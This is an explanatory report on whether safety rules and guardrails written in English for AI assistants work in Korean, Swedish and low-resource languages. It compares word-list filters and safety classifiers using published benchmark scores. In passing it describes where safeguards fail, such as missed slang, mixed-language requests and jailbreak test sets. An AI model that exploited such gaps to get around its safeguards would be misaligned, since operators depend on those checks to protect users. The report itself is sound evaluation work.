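# Do behavioural rules written in English carry over to other languages?

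## What does it mean for a rule to carry over to another language?

Companies that offer an AI model to the public give it behavioural rules, which state what it must or must not do, such as which requests to refuse and which topics to stay on. Developers usually write these rules in English, but people use the model in many other languages, since modern language models generally answer in the language of the question. A rule carries over to another language when the model makes the same decisions under it as it does in English, and those decisions still suit the country where people are using it.

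A bank might give its assistant one rule, written in English: discuss only banking, and give no investment advice. Some of its customers use the assistant in Korean or Swedish. If a customer asks in English whether to sell her shares, the assistant politely refuses. It may or may not refuse the same question in Korean, depending partly on how the bank enforces the rule.

### Where a rule takes effect

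A bank can enforce its rule in four ways. A word list or text pattern is ordinary software that blocks messages matching stored words or character sequences. A safety classifier is a separate model that labels a message or reply as allowed or not allowed. It does not chat or answer questions itself, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the assistant's model receives before the customer's messages and must follow when answering. Trained refusals come from the model's developer, who uses human feedback and example replies before release to train the model to refuse certain requests without being instructed to.

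A fixed-category classifier learns a set list of harm types in training and can only sort messages into those. A policy-reading classifier receives the text of the policy when it runs and judges the message against it. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for African languages, calls the two "static" and "dynamic". A fixed-category classifier trained to detect hate speech and weapons has no label for "not about banking", so the bank would need a policy-reading classifier or would have to train its own.

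The bank can edit its word list, its classifier's policy and its system prompt, but it usually cannot change the model's trained refusals. The developer of a general-purpose model has little reason to train it to avoid investment questions, since other clients may be stockbrokers. Trained refusals mostly cover things that nearly every operator wants refused, such as help with weapons. They also depend on large collections of examples and human ratings, which exist mainly for English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, concludes that refusals learned in English do not transfer reliably to other languages.

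Most real systems combine several of these layers, so it is hard to tell which one failed. If the assistant recommends a fund to a Korean customer, the classifier may have missed the question, the model may have ignored its system prompt, or both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the same problem for even the most dangerous uses in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Safety performance can drop outside English, but it remains unclear whether the model, the classifiers around it or both are responsible. The brief therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

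### Policy language and conversation language

The policy language is the language the rule is written in. The conversation language is the language the user and the system write in. The two can vary independently, so English and Korean give four combinations. People often confuse the two when they ask whether a system "works in Korean".

| Policy language | Conversation language | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
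| English | English | The case in which head office wrote and tried out the rule |
| English | Korean or Swedish | The usual deployment: one English rule for every market |
| Korean or Swedish | Korean or Swedish | The local branch has its own version of the rule |
| Korean or Swedish | English | A foreign resident in Seoul writes in English to the branch's assistant |

The usual arrangement is an English rule with a foreign-language conversation, because the bank then has only one text to maintain and get approved by its lawyers, and nobody has to check a translation. It is also the most demanding arrangement for the model, which has to read a rule in one language and recognise a breach of it in another. A word list can't do this unless somebody adds the foreign words. With trained refusals, the model has no rule to read during the conversation, so the policy language is in effect the language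 of the training examples.

Few experiments cover all four combinations. Abdullahi and colleagues cover three, leaving out a rule in the local language with an English conversation. Pakzad and Nissani's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* covers all four, using English and Farsi.

An experiment close to the bank's situation is somewhat reassuring. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, tested a Korean business assistant that reads a company policy and chooses one of seven actions, including answering, asking for a missing fact, passing the case to a human and refusing. A program computed the right action for each scenario, so the correct answers did not depend on anyone's reading of the text. The researchers then had every scenario written afresh in English instead of translated, and varied the languages of the policy document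 and the surrounding instructions independently. When the model could reason before deciding, it chose the right action in 89.2% of cases with everything in Korean, 88.3% with everything in English, and 89.6% with English instructions around a Korean document. Rewriting the same scenarios in Korean shifted the score by about half a percentage point, so changing the language had an effect of the same order as changing the wording.

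Han and colleagues call this no detectable loss and do not claim it proves the two languages are equal. Their model learned its policy decisions from Korean examples and was then tested in English, which it may already have known well. The bank has the opposite problem, and a model that learned its rules in English might do worse in Swedish. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that a change of language must break a written policy.

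### Three ways to fail

When a rule does break, it can break in quite different ways.

The system may fail to recognise the violation. Suppose a customer in Seoul asks whether he should do *multagi* on his Samsung shares. The word literally means adding water, and Korean investors use it for buying more of a falling stock to lower their average purchase price. The customer is asking for investment advice, but a classifier trained on little Korean financial slang may not recognise the request, however well it understands the rule.

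Or the system may interpret the rule itself differently. If the bank translates its policy into Korean, the translator has to pick a word for "advice". *Joeon* covers any friendly tip, while *jamun* suggests professional consultation and appears in the name of the licensed advisory business. If the policy uses *jamun*, the system could allow a casual "I'd hold on to them if I were you". Even a faithful translation can shift decisions, as Pakzad and Nissani found. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, made Farsi versions, and collected replies from three chat models. Three classifiers then scored each reply against an English policy and its Farsi translation. The two policy texts meant the same thing, so the scores should have matched. Depending on which chat model had written the reply, FlowJudge's two scores differed by at least two points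 on a five-point scale in 0 to 3% of cases, and Glider's in 36 to 53%. The third classifier, built on the general model GPT-5-nano, gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which differed between the two policy versions in 10 to 21% of cases.

FlowJudge gave high scores to nearly everything, so its steadiness may reflect leniency more than understanding, as Pakzad and Nissani point out. They also ran FlowJudge and Glider only once each, so some of Glider's swings could be noise that would also appear between two runs of the same English policy. But a gap of half the cases is unlikely to be all noise, and when Glider worked from the Farsi text, it also invented names that appeared nowhere in the reply.

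Finally, the system may apply the rule exactly as written and still get a bad result, because the rule does not fit local norms or law. Swedish banks offer an investment savings account with its own tax treatment, called an *investeringssparkonto*. Asking how to open one is an ordinary banking question for a Swedish customer, but a system that applied the English rule literally might refuse to answer. The legal line between information and advice also depends on the country, so the same rule could be too strict in one country and too loose in another. Whether countries differ much on what is inappropriate or off topic is a separate question, which the bank could not answer by improving the system's language skills.

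The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes multilingual weaknesses, where a change of language or script alters what the model does, from multicultural ones, where local institutions and norms alter what counts as harmful. It advises testing for them separately and in combination. The distinction affects the remedy. Better Korean training data may help with *multagi*, and a clearer policy text may help with "advice", but the Swedish account needs a different rule. A system could reach policy equivalence, meaning that two language versions of a policy lead to the same decisions on matched cases within a stated margin, and still turn away Swedish savers in both languages.

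### Counting the failures

To compare a filter in two languages, researchers need to count its mistakes in each. The most common single score hides the mistake the bank would care about most. Researchers rely mainly on three measures.

Recall is the share of real violations that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged messages that really are violations. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

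F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, the bank collects 1,000 customer messages in English and has a matched set in Korean. Of the English messages, 100 ask for investment advice and 900 are harmless. The bank runs the same filter on both sets.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 100) | 90 | 60 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged (of 900) | 45 | 9 |
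| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The filter misses 40 violations in Korean, compared with 10 in English, but its F1 score falls only from 0.77 to 0.71. It flags far fewer messages in Korean, 69 against 135, so it misses more violations but also wrongly flags fewer innocent customers. F1 counts both kinds of error, so the drop in false flags offsets most of the rise in missed violations. Accuracy is even more misleading because it improves slightly, from 945 messages judged correctly in English to 951 in Korean.

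A filter can also err in the other direction. It might catch every violation in Swedish but also block a third of the questions about mortgages. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request and found that some classifiers blocked more harmless actions while others missed more attacks.

Abdullahi and colleagues report that one policy-reading classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored an F1 of 97 when the policy and conversation were both in English, 85 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 78 when both were. The drop is large, but F1 combines missed violations and needless blocking into one score, and a bank would want to know how much each contributed.

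An average over several languages can also hide a poor result in one of them. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, took published harmlessness scores for four chat models in up to ten languages and reported each model's lowest score alongside its average. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had the highest average, 86, but its lowest score was 63, compared with 70 for Google's PaLM-2. These models are long obsolete, but the same problem can arise with any average. How well the filter works for a Swedish-speaking customer depends on its performance in Swedish, not its average across languages.

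### How far the research has centred on English

In their systematic review *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. Their most consistent finding is that models tend to be safer in English than in other languages. They also note that developers train safety classifiers mostly on English data that reflects Western norms.

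The datasets in the review cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19, Italian in 18 and Korean in 12, and all four are among the ten most frequent languages after English. Swedish is not in the top ten, and Han and colleagues, Pakzad and Nissani, and Abdullahi and colleagues did not include it in their experiments. For the bank's Swedish customers, the results above are therefore evidence by analogy at best.

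Low-resource languages, such as Ewe and Yoruba in West Africa, have little text available for training models and are even worse off. The review borrows a six-step scale that runs from languages with abundant data and strong institutional support down to languages with almost no digital presence. About 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the top step, and under 8% include one from the bottom. Korean and Swedish are not low-resource languages, so a failure in Yoruba is a poor predictor of what will happen in Swedish.

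Yong and colleagues found the same tilt toward English in an earlier survey of nearly 300 papers from computational linguistics venues. Researchers had studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language, and half of the English-only papers did not name the language. Developers did not do much better. Of 24 leading models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

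Existing tests also don't fully cover the subject matter of the bank's rule. Krasnodębska and colleagues sort the harms that researchers test for into 17 categories, of which toxic language gets the most attention. The list includes unqualified financial advice, alongside legal and medical advice, so "give no investment advice" at least resembles something researchers have measured. The list doesn't include going off topic, although an ordinary customer is more likely to break "discuss only banking" than the half of the rule about investment advice.

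## Do word lists and text patterns work outside English?

A word list is the easiest of the bank's four tools to set up and the most dependent on its author's language. It can block a question about investments only if someone has predicted which words the customer will use and in what form.

Companies still put word filters around modern AI models. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a help page for Amazon's guardrail service, describes a filter that blocks exact matches to a ready-made profanity list or to words the operator adds. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* describes a similar product that by default matches only whole words and ignores capitalisation.

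### How the matching works

A typical filter first normalises the message by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters. It then splits the message into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, and compares each word with the list. If the bank has listed "shares", the message "Should I sell my SHARES?" becomes *should*, *i*, *sell*, *my* and *shares*, and the last word matches.

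A developer can also search for the listed string anywhere in the message without first splitting it into words. This substring matching finds "share" inside "shareholder", but it also finds "ass" inside "bass". Researchers on Meta's translation project *No Language Left Behind* (2022) compiled lists of offensive words for 200 languages. They avoided such false matches by counting a word only if it stood between spaces or at the end of a line.

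The splitting step depends most on features of English, where spaces separate words and a noun has only a few forms. Some software also builds English into its definition of a word. Developers often write their lists as regular expressions, patterns that describe many strings at once and can include a marker for the edge of a word. In JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, only unaccented Latin letters, digits and the underscore count as parts of words for this marker. A pattern that looks for a Korean word between two such markers therefore finds nothing in an ordinary Korean sentence, and the developer gets no error message.

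Patterns for numbers depend on the country more than the language. A filter for US Social Security numbers matches groups of three, two and four digits. Swedish personal numbers usually have six digits and then four, and Korean resident registration numbers have six and then seven. Unlike words, these numbers have fixed formats, but a filter would need a new pattern for each country.

### Korean endings, spaces and syllables

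Suppose the bank bans *jusik* (주식), the Korean word for shares. Korean speakers attach particles, short endings that show a noun's role in the sentence, directly to the noun. Spacing also varies, so "stock investment" may appear as one word or two.

| Message | Meaning | Whole-word filter | Substring filter | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 주식 살까요? | Should I buy shares? | Blocks | Blocks | Block |
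| 주식을 살까요? | The same, with an object particle | Allows | Blocks | Block |
| 주식투자를 할까요? | Should I invest in shares? | Allows | Blocks | Block |
| 주식회사 계좌를 열고 싶어요 | I'd like to open a company account | Allows | Blocks | Allow |

Whole-word matching misses two of the three violations. Substring matching catches all three but also blocks the business customer, because the Korean term for a stock corporation, *jusikhoesa* (literally "share company"), contains *jusik*, the word for "share".

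Verbs are even harder to match. The dictionary form of "to sell" is *palda* (팔다), but a customer wondering whether to sell writes *palkkayo* (팔까요), and in *paneun* (파는), "selling", the stem loses its final consonant. The bank could list only the stem, *pal*, but that is also the word for "arm" and for "eight".

Computers can also store the same Korean word in two ways. Korean letters combine into square syllable blocks, and Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has codes both for whole syllables and for the letters inside them. UnicodeFYI's *Korean Hangul System* counts 11,172 whole syllables. *Jusik* is two characters in composed form (주, 식) and five in decomposed form (ㅈ, ㅜ, ㅅ, ㅣ, ㄱ). The two forms look identical on screen, but a simple comparison treats them as different. UnicodeFYI explains that a word typed on macOS, which tends to use decomposed text, can therefore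 fail to match the same word stored on a Linux server.

The bank can solve this problem by converting both its list and every message to the same standard form, using one of those defined in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020). The composed form is safer for substring matching in Korean. In decomposed text, the four letters of *jusi* (주시), "close watching", are also the first four letters of *jusik*, so a search for *jusi* would also find *jusik*.

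The other problems have no such solution, and they are common. Woo, Park and Kim (2022), in *Profane or Not*, studied chat from a test run of the Korean online game ArcheAge, whose developer kept a list of 1,959 banned terms. They drew 5,000 random lines that the list had flagged, and human readers judged 1,396 of them, or 28%, to be harmless. Some contained a word with two senses, such as *sajeong*, which can mean "circumstances" or "ejaculation". Others contained a banned string by accident, as in *balbohogu*, a foot protector, whose last two syllables spell *hogu*, "pushover". Missing spaces caused more errors. In the Korean for "have to", one word ends in *-ya* and the next begins with *han-*, and without the space they form *yahan*, "sexy". A bank customer who wrote "I have to pay" without the space would trigger the same entry.

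The 28% is a share of flagged lines, so the list's precision was 72%. The study doesn't report recall or a false positive rate, because the readers saw only lines the list had flagged. A list for the bank's rule would probably be less precise, because "shares" is a much more ordinary word than most profanities.

### Swedish compounds and the letters å, ä and ö

Swedish speakers put the definite article at the end of the noun and write compounds as one word. If the bank bans *råd*, "advice", it also has to deal with *rådet*, "the advice", and *placeringsråd*, "investment advice".

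| Message | Meaning | Whole-word filter | Substring filter | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kan du ge mig ett råd om aktier? | Can you give me some advice on shares? | Blocks | Blocks | Block |
| Vilka placeringsråd har du? | What investment advice do you have? | Allows | Blocks | Block |
| I vilket område ligger kontoret? | What area is the branch in? | Allows | Blocks | Allow |
| Har jag råd med lånet? | Can I afford the loan? | Blocks | Blocks | Allow |

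Each setting gets two of the four messages wrong. Both block the message from the customer who asks whether she can afford a loan, because *ha råd*, "to afford", contains *råd*, which also means "advice". Banning *aktie*, "share", would cause the same problem as in Korean, since the Swedish word for a limited company is *aktiebolag*.

Normalisation can make things worse. Programmers often strip accents so that a search for "cafe" finds "café", but in Swedish å, ä and ö are separate letters. Stripping turns *råd* into *rad*, "row", so even the whole-word filter would block a customer who mentions paying late three months in a row (*tre månader i rad*). The substring filter would also find *rad* in *sparad*, "saved", and *registrerad*, "registered", both common in banking. If the software strips accents from the messages but not from the word list, *råd* never matches.

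No published study appears to give the recall or false positive rate of a Swedish word list. The closest is *Monitoring Targeted Hate in Online Environments* (Isbister, Sahlgren and colleagues, 2018), which searched about three million comments on immigration-critical websites for hate directed at 23 Swedish politicians. The researchers built their lists by reading Swedish posts, then had software suggest similar words. To limit false matches, they counted a listed term only when it came directly before or after a politician's full name. Even so, "I don't think Stefan Löfven is stupid" was counted as hate. Commenters also often called Löfven, then the prime minister, by nicknames such as "the welder", which a search for full names would miss. The researchers found no death threats, but could not tell whether there were none or the method had missed them.

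Other Swedish work has focused on trained models. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes one project that collected 17,330 forum posts for such models, and *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that hate speech research in Nordic languages is still limited. So the Swedish examples above show how a list can fail, but not how often this happens.

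### Prefixes in Bantu languages

In Zulu, a Bantu language of southern Africa, the beginning of a word changes as well. "Money" is *imali*, "and money" is *nemali*, and "about money" is *ngemali*. A whole-word filter for *imali* misses the other two. A filter for the letters *mali* anywhere in a word catches all three, but it also catches *Somalia*.

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, tested Meta's list for another Bantu language, Kinyarwanda. They machine-translated about 473,000 English sentences describing people of different backgrounds, to see whether the translation software introduced offensive words. A native speaker read all 5,264 translations that the list flagged and judged only 5.9% of them harmless. But on a set of ordinary formal sentences, the list flagged 23, and 19 of those were harmless.

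The list was the same in both tests, but the second set contained very few real violations, so most of the flags there were false alarms. Most messages to a bank are also harmless, so the second result is the better guide to how the list would perform there.

The linguist also checked 255 unflagged Kinyarwanda sentences for inflected forms missing from the list and found none. This is mildly encouraging about prefixes, but most of those sentences probably contained nothing offensive, so it is only weak evidence about recall.

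### Why translating the list is not enough

The bank could have its English list translated, which is roughly how Meta's lists began. But an English word rarely has a single counterpart in another language. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes an attempt to translate 50 English profanities into German, Italian, French and Spanish with a multilingual dictionary. The dictionary returned many candidates, including the Italian *avvitare*, which has a sexual sense but normally means to screw something in. Native speakers had to remove every word that was not clearly profane.

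A translation can also be more offensive than the original. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that translation software sometimes rendered "queer" as *marica*, a much harsher Spanish word. Leaving the English list untranslated is no safer. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines a widely used English blocklist that was created to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, and that developers later used to filter training text for language models. The list includes "sex", which is also the Swedish word for "six", so a bank that applied it in Sweden would block questions about six-month loans.

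Local slang causes the opposite problem, because the English list has no entry to translate. A translator working from a list of English investment terms would not arrive at *multagi*. Meta's researchers let translators add about forty terms of their own per language, but found it hard to set the limit, because unrestricted additions brought in noise and restrictions left gaps. The finished lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries.

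To test the lists, the researchers machine-translated English internet comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not. The average in this table covers only languages for which the translation software passed a quality threshold.

| | English | French | Average across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71.4% | 63.6% | 22.8% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Precision | 62.8% | 59.6% | 56.0% |

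French loses only about eight points of recall, so a translated list can keep most of its value in some languages. On average, though, the lists miss more than three quarters of the violations. Part of the drop in recall may come from the test itself, since machine translation can soften an insult or remove it. Spaces were not enough to separate words in Korean, Chinese and several other languages, so the researchers used software that cuts text into frequently recurring pieces. They built their lists to check translations and warned against assuming that the lists would work for content moderation.

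In later checks, Costa-jussà and colleagues excluded Korean for technical reasons and had nobody check the Swedish results by hand, which leaves gaps for both of this report's main languages. They also dropped Igbo, a Nigerian language, because too many entries on the Igbo word list were offensive only in certain contexts.

Building a word list from local words avoids translation errors, but the words can still be ambiguous. *SOLD* (2022), a collection of 10,000 tweets in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, reports what share of the tweets found with each keyword were offensive. For most keywords it was between 30% and 50%, so a filter built on those words would flag more inoffensive tweets than offensive ones.

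### Comparing lists with trained classifiers

A trained classifier usually does better than a word list. *Seamless* (2023), another Meta translation project, compared the two on transcribed speech. At the same precision, the classifier raised recall by almost 30% on average across languages. In the ArcheAge study, Woo and colleagues trained a small model to recheck the lines that the list had flagged. Its best version judged 90.4% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the list alone. A slightly less accurate version, for which they give fuller results, cleared 79% of the harmless lines but also let through 7% of the profane ones. This kind of second check can reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch violations that the list missed.

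Many violations contain no listed word. *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection* (2020) makes this point about hate speech, and it also applies to the bank. For example, "Should I put my savings into Samsung?" is a request for investment advice that contains neither "shares" nor "advice".

Training a model on a word list's decisions does not solve this problem. For *APEACH* (2022), a Korean hate speech test, researchers used a dictionary of roughly 200 offensive terms to label about 500,000 sentences automatically, then trained a model on the labelled sentences. The model's F1 score was only 0.59.

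Even a classifier trained on human judgements can behave like a word list. An early version of the model in *Korean Online Hate Speech Dataset for Multilabel Classification* (2022) flagged any sentence that mentioned gay, Chinese or Filipino people, whatever the context, so the researchers added about 11,000 sentences, most of them neutral, to correct it. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) describes a model that associated *Diät*, "diet", with hate because its training data contained so many angry posts about *Diätenerhöhung*, a pay rise for politicians. *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish* (2019) reports that its classifier often marked harmless sentences containing *svensken*, "the Swede", as offensive because insults to Swedes were so common in the training data.

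## Do safety classifiers stay accurate in Korean, Swedish and low-resource languages?

A safety classifier scores a whole message, so Korean particles and Swedish compounds should cause fewer errors than they do with a word list. The best recent classifiers lose only a few points of F1 between English and Korean, though one trained for English lost 41 points on a test of toxic language. Almost nobody has published a separate score for Swedish. A commercial filter did no better than guessing in Burmese.

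### How a classifier learns its categories

The developer of a fixed-category classifier starts with a list of harm types. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), a study of safety classifiers in Polish, lists the 14 types used by Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers. They include violent crimes, hate and "specialized advice", the type closest to the bank's ban on investment advice. The developer then collects messages and replies of each type, adds harmless ones, labels them all, and trains an existing language model to produce the right label.

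*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the training data was made for Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team had language models write requests for each type of harm using given keywords, such as "TNT" for explosives. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. The team labelled the examples by having several models vote, and used translation software to put the material into 15 more languages. Of the 1.19 million examples in the final set, 27% are in Chinese, 22% in English and 10% in Korean. The published breakdown does not list Swedish separately, and all the smaller languages together make up less than 6%.

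The Qwen Team nevertheless lists 119 supported languages and dialects, and credits the underlying language model, Qwen3, for good results in languages with little safety training data. This is plausible, because a multilingual model has already learned from text in many languages before safety training. It tends to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Safety training then links some of those meanings to the label "unsafe". If a question about bombs in English and its Swedish translation have similar representations, training on the English question also changes how the model classifies the Swedish one.

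How accurate a safety classifier stays in another language depends on how proficient the model is in that language. The Qwen Team tested WildGuard, a classifier trained for English, on detecting harmful chatbot replies. It scored an F1 of 74.5 in English, 65.2 in Korean and 44.4 in Arabic.

Adding training examples in other languages can also backfire. If most of the Swedish examples are attacks, the classifier may learn to treat Swedish itself as a warning sign. To avoid this, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which trained a classifier in 46 languages, balanced harmful and harmless examples across languages.

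### PolyGuard and its translated data

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for this report's two main languages, because its 17 languages include both Korean and Swedish. It released a family of classifiers, the 1.91 million samples they were trained on, and 29,000 test samples. About 1.47 million of the training samples are machine translations of an English collection of chatbot requests and replies. The rest are real conversations between people and chatbots in various languages.

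The researchers labelled the English samples with the help of Llama Guard 3 and two large language models, then copied each label to the translations. The test set contains only samples from the same English collection and their translations. GPT-4o translated each sample, checked the translation for errors and revised it. Bilingual readers checked a small subset and rarely found that translation had changed whether a message was harmful.

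A Korean item in this test is therefore an English request translated into Korean. It can show whether a classifier understands Korean, but not whether it recognises harms that Koreans would phrase in their own way, such as *multagi*.

The translations used for training were rougher. In a trial on 1,725 samples, GPT-4o judged 74% of the Korean translations of user requests to be entirely correct, but only 41% of the translations of chatbot replies. Removing poor translations did not reliably help, as one version of PolyGuard then did worse on most tests while another did better.

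PolyGuard's main version scored an F1 of 87.1 for harmful requests and 74.1 for harmful replies on the translated test, compared with 68.0 and 65.7 for Llama Guard 3. These scores cover all 17 languages together, and Kumar and colleagues publish no separate scores for Korean or Swedish.

PolyGuard leads partly because its training data resembles the test. When the researchers trained it only on the real conversations, its average score on the translated test fell from 84 to 65, while its scores on two groups of outside tests hardly changed. A bank's customers write their own messages instead of translating English ones, so the outside tests are the better guide.

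### Korean scores against English

The Qwen Team later tested PolyGuard and several other classifiers one language at a time, which provides the missing results for Korean. The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful replies in PolyGuard's data and toxic prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual dataset.

| Classifier | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, Korean | Toxic prompts, English | Toxic prompts, Korean |
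|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 65.2 | 93.9 | 52.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 51.9 | 37.6 | 42.1 |
| PolyGuard | 77.7 | 73.6 | 91.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 78.4 | 77.8 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 78.9 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 54.9 |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were both trained on Korean safety examples, score at most six points lower in Korean than in English, provided Qwen3Guard runs in its strict mode. WildGuard loses 9 points on harmful replies and 41 on toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 also loses at most six points, although Korean is not among the eight languages it officially supports. However, a small drop doesn't mean a classifier is accurate in Korean if its English score is also poor. Llama Guard 3 scores poorly on toxic prompts in both languages, and Llama Guard 4 scores slightly higher in Korean than in English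 but misses or misjudges many cases in both.

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same classifier, which sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. The operator decides whether to block controversial messages (strict) or allow them (loose). Switching from strict to loose lowers the score on toxic prompts by 17 points in English and 31 in Korean, probably because the classifier labels more of the Korean insults controversial. A bank that tested the loose setting in English and then used it in Korean would get a noticeably worse filter.

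A small check in *Lost in Refusal* (2026) also suggests that the gap is larger than it appears with translated replies. The paper compared a classifier's verdicts with reference labels for answers that a chatbot had written in four languages. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 120 answers in all.

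Korean customers may also mix languages, for instance by using "ETF" or "portfolio" in a Korean sentence. Kumar and colleagues tested classifiers on harmful requests that switch languages partway through. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 on these requests, while Llama Guard 3's stayed at about 80. MD Judge, another open classifier, dropped from 91.2 to 50.0, so an operator should test mixed messages separately.

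On the harmful replies, the Qwen Team reports Swedish only as part of an average with Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese and Thai. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard averaged 77.0 across these eight languages, close to its 78.4 in English. If the other seven languages did no better on average than English, Swedish scored at least 67, which rules out a collapse but still allows a drop of ten points.

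Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report an F1 of 83.1 for replies on the same test across all 17 languages, against 78.1 for the best earlier classifier. They trained their multilingual version on PolyGuard's data, so it shares PolyGuard's advantage on this test. They also found that an early English version mostly judged the user's request and ignored the reply. Given the same request with one safe and one harmful reply, it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of cases. A classifier's high score on Korean replies may therefore come partly from judging the requests that came with them.

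### Why the gap depends on the test

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of classifier. Kumar and colleagues also used XSafety and MultiJail, two sets of requests that other researchers wrote to test whether chatbots would give harmful answers. The table compares F1 in English with F1 in the other languages of each set.

| Classifier | XSafety, English | XSafety, other languages | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other languages |
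|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard | 72.1 | 35.3 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| Google's moderation tool | 50.4 | 41.8 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| MD Judge | 69.0 | 17.2 | 91.2 | 38.5 |

All eleven classifiers in the study score lower outside English on XSafety. Llama Guard 3 loses more than half its score, and so does PolyGuard, despite its multilingual training. Llama Guard 3 scores almost equally well in every language on MultiJail, so its drop would not show up in a test on MultiJail alone.

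The drop doesn't seem to come from how the researchers labelled the requests, because two different sets of labels give nearly the same results. Some requests in both datasets are harmless in themselves, so the researchers had GPT-4o decide which ones were unsafe, once with Llama Guard's instructions and once with those of another classifier, Aegis. With the Aegis labels, PolyGuard's score still falls from 74.9 to 37.1 on XSafety.

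Kumar and colleagues do not explain the fall. They suggest that XSafety's short prompts put PolyGuard at a disadvantage against Google's tool, because PolyGuard was trained on longer texts. But the English prompts are presumably just as short, so prompt length doesn't explain the difference between languages.

One possible explanation is that the share of harmful requests differs between the English and multilingual parts. As with the Kinyarwanda word list, the same filter gets a lower F1 score on a test with fewer violations. A filter that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages has an F1 of 86 when 500 of 1,000 messages are violations, but only 38 when 20 are. This is a guess, because the study does not report how many requests GPT-4o labelled as unsafe in each language.

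Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same oddity in *BABELSAFE*, a newer comparison that ran ten existing fixed-category classifiers on six older multilingual benchmarks. None scored above 44 on XSafety, although the best reached 85 on MultiJail and 97 on RTP-LX. Because every classifier did badly on XSafety and several did well on the other benchmarks, the test itself may be at fault, and it is weak evidence about language until someone checks its labels.

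PolyGuard averaged 77 across all six benchmarks, and Nvidia's Nemotron classifier, trained with a method called CultureGuard, averaged 76. The largest Qwen3Guard averaged 69, Llama Guard 3 averaged 60 and OpenAI's moderation tool averaged 57. Llama Guard 4 averaged 55, five points below Llama Guard 3, so a newer version is not necessarily better outside English. Zhao and colleagues' own small classifier averaged 79.

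The studies also report different scores for the same classifier on the same test. Zhao and colleagues give PolyGuard an F1 of 57 for detecting harmful replies in its own test. Its developers and the Qwen Team both found 74, and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, found 76. Llama Guard 3 scored 64 on RTP-LX in Zhao and colleagues' tests but 45 to 47 in the other three studies. Researchers may have set different cut-offs for what counts as toxic, or given the classifiers different amounts of context. These differences of about 17 points are larger than most of the gaps between English and Korean, so a bank comparing two languages should take both scores from the same study.

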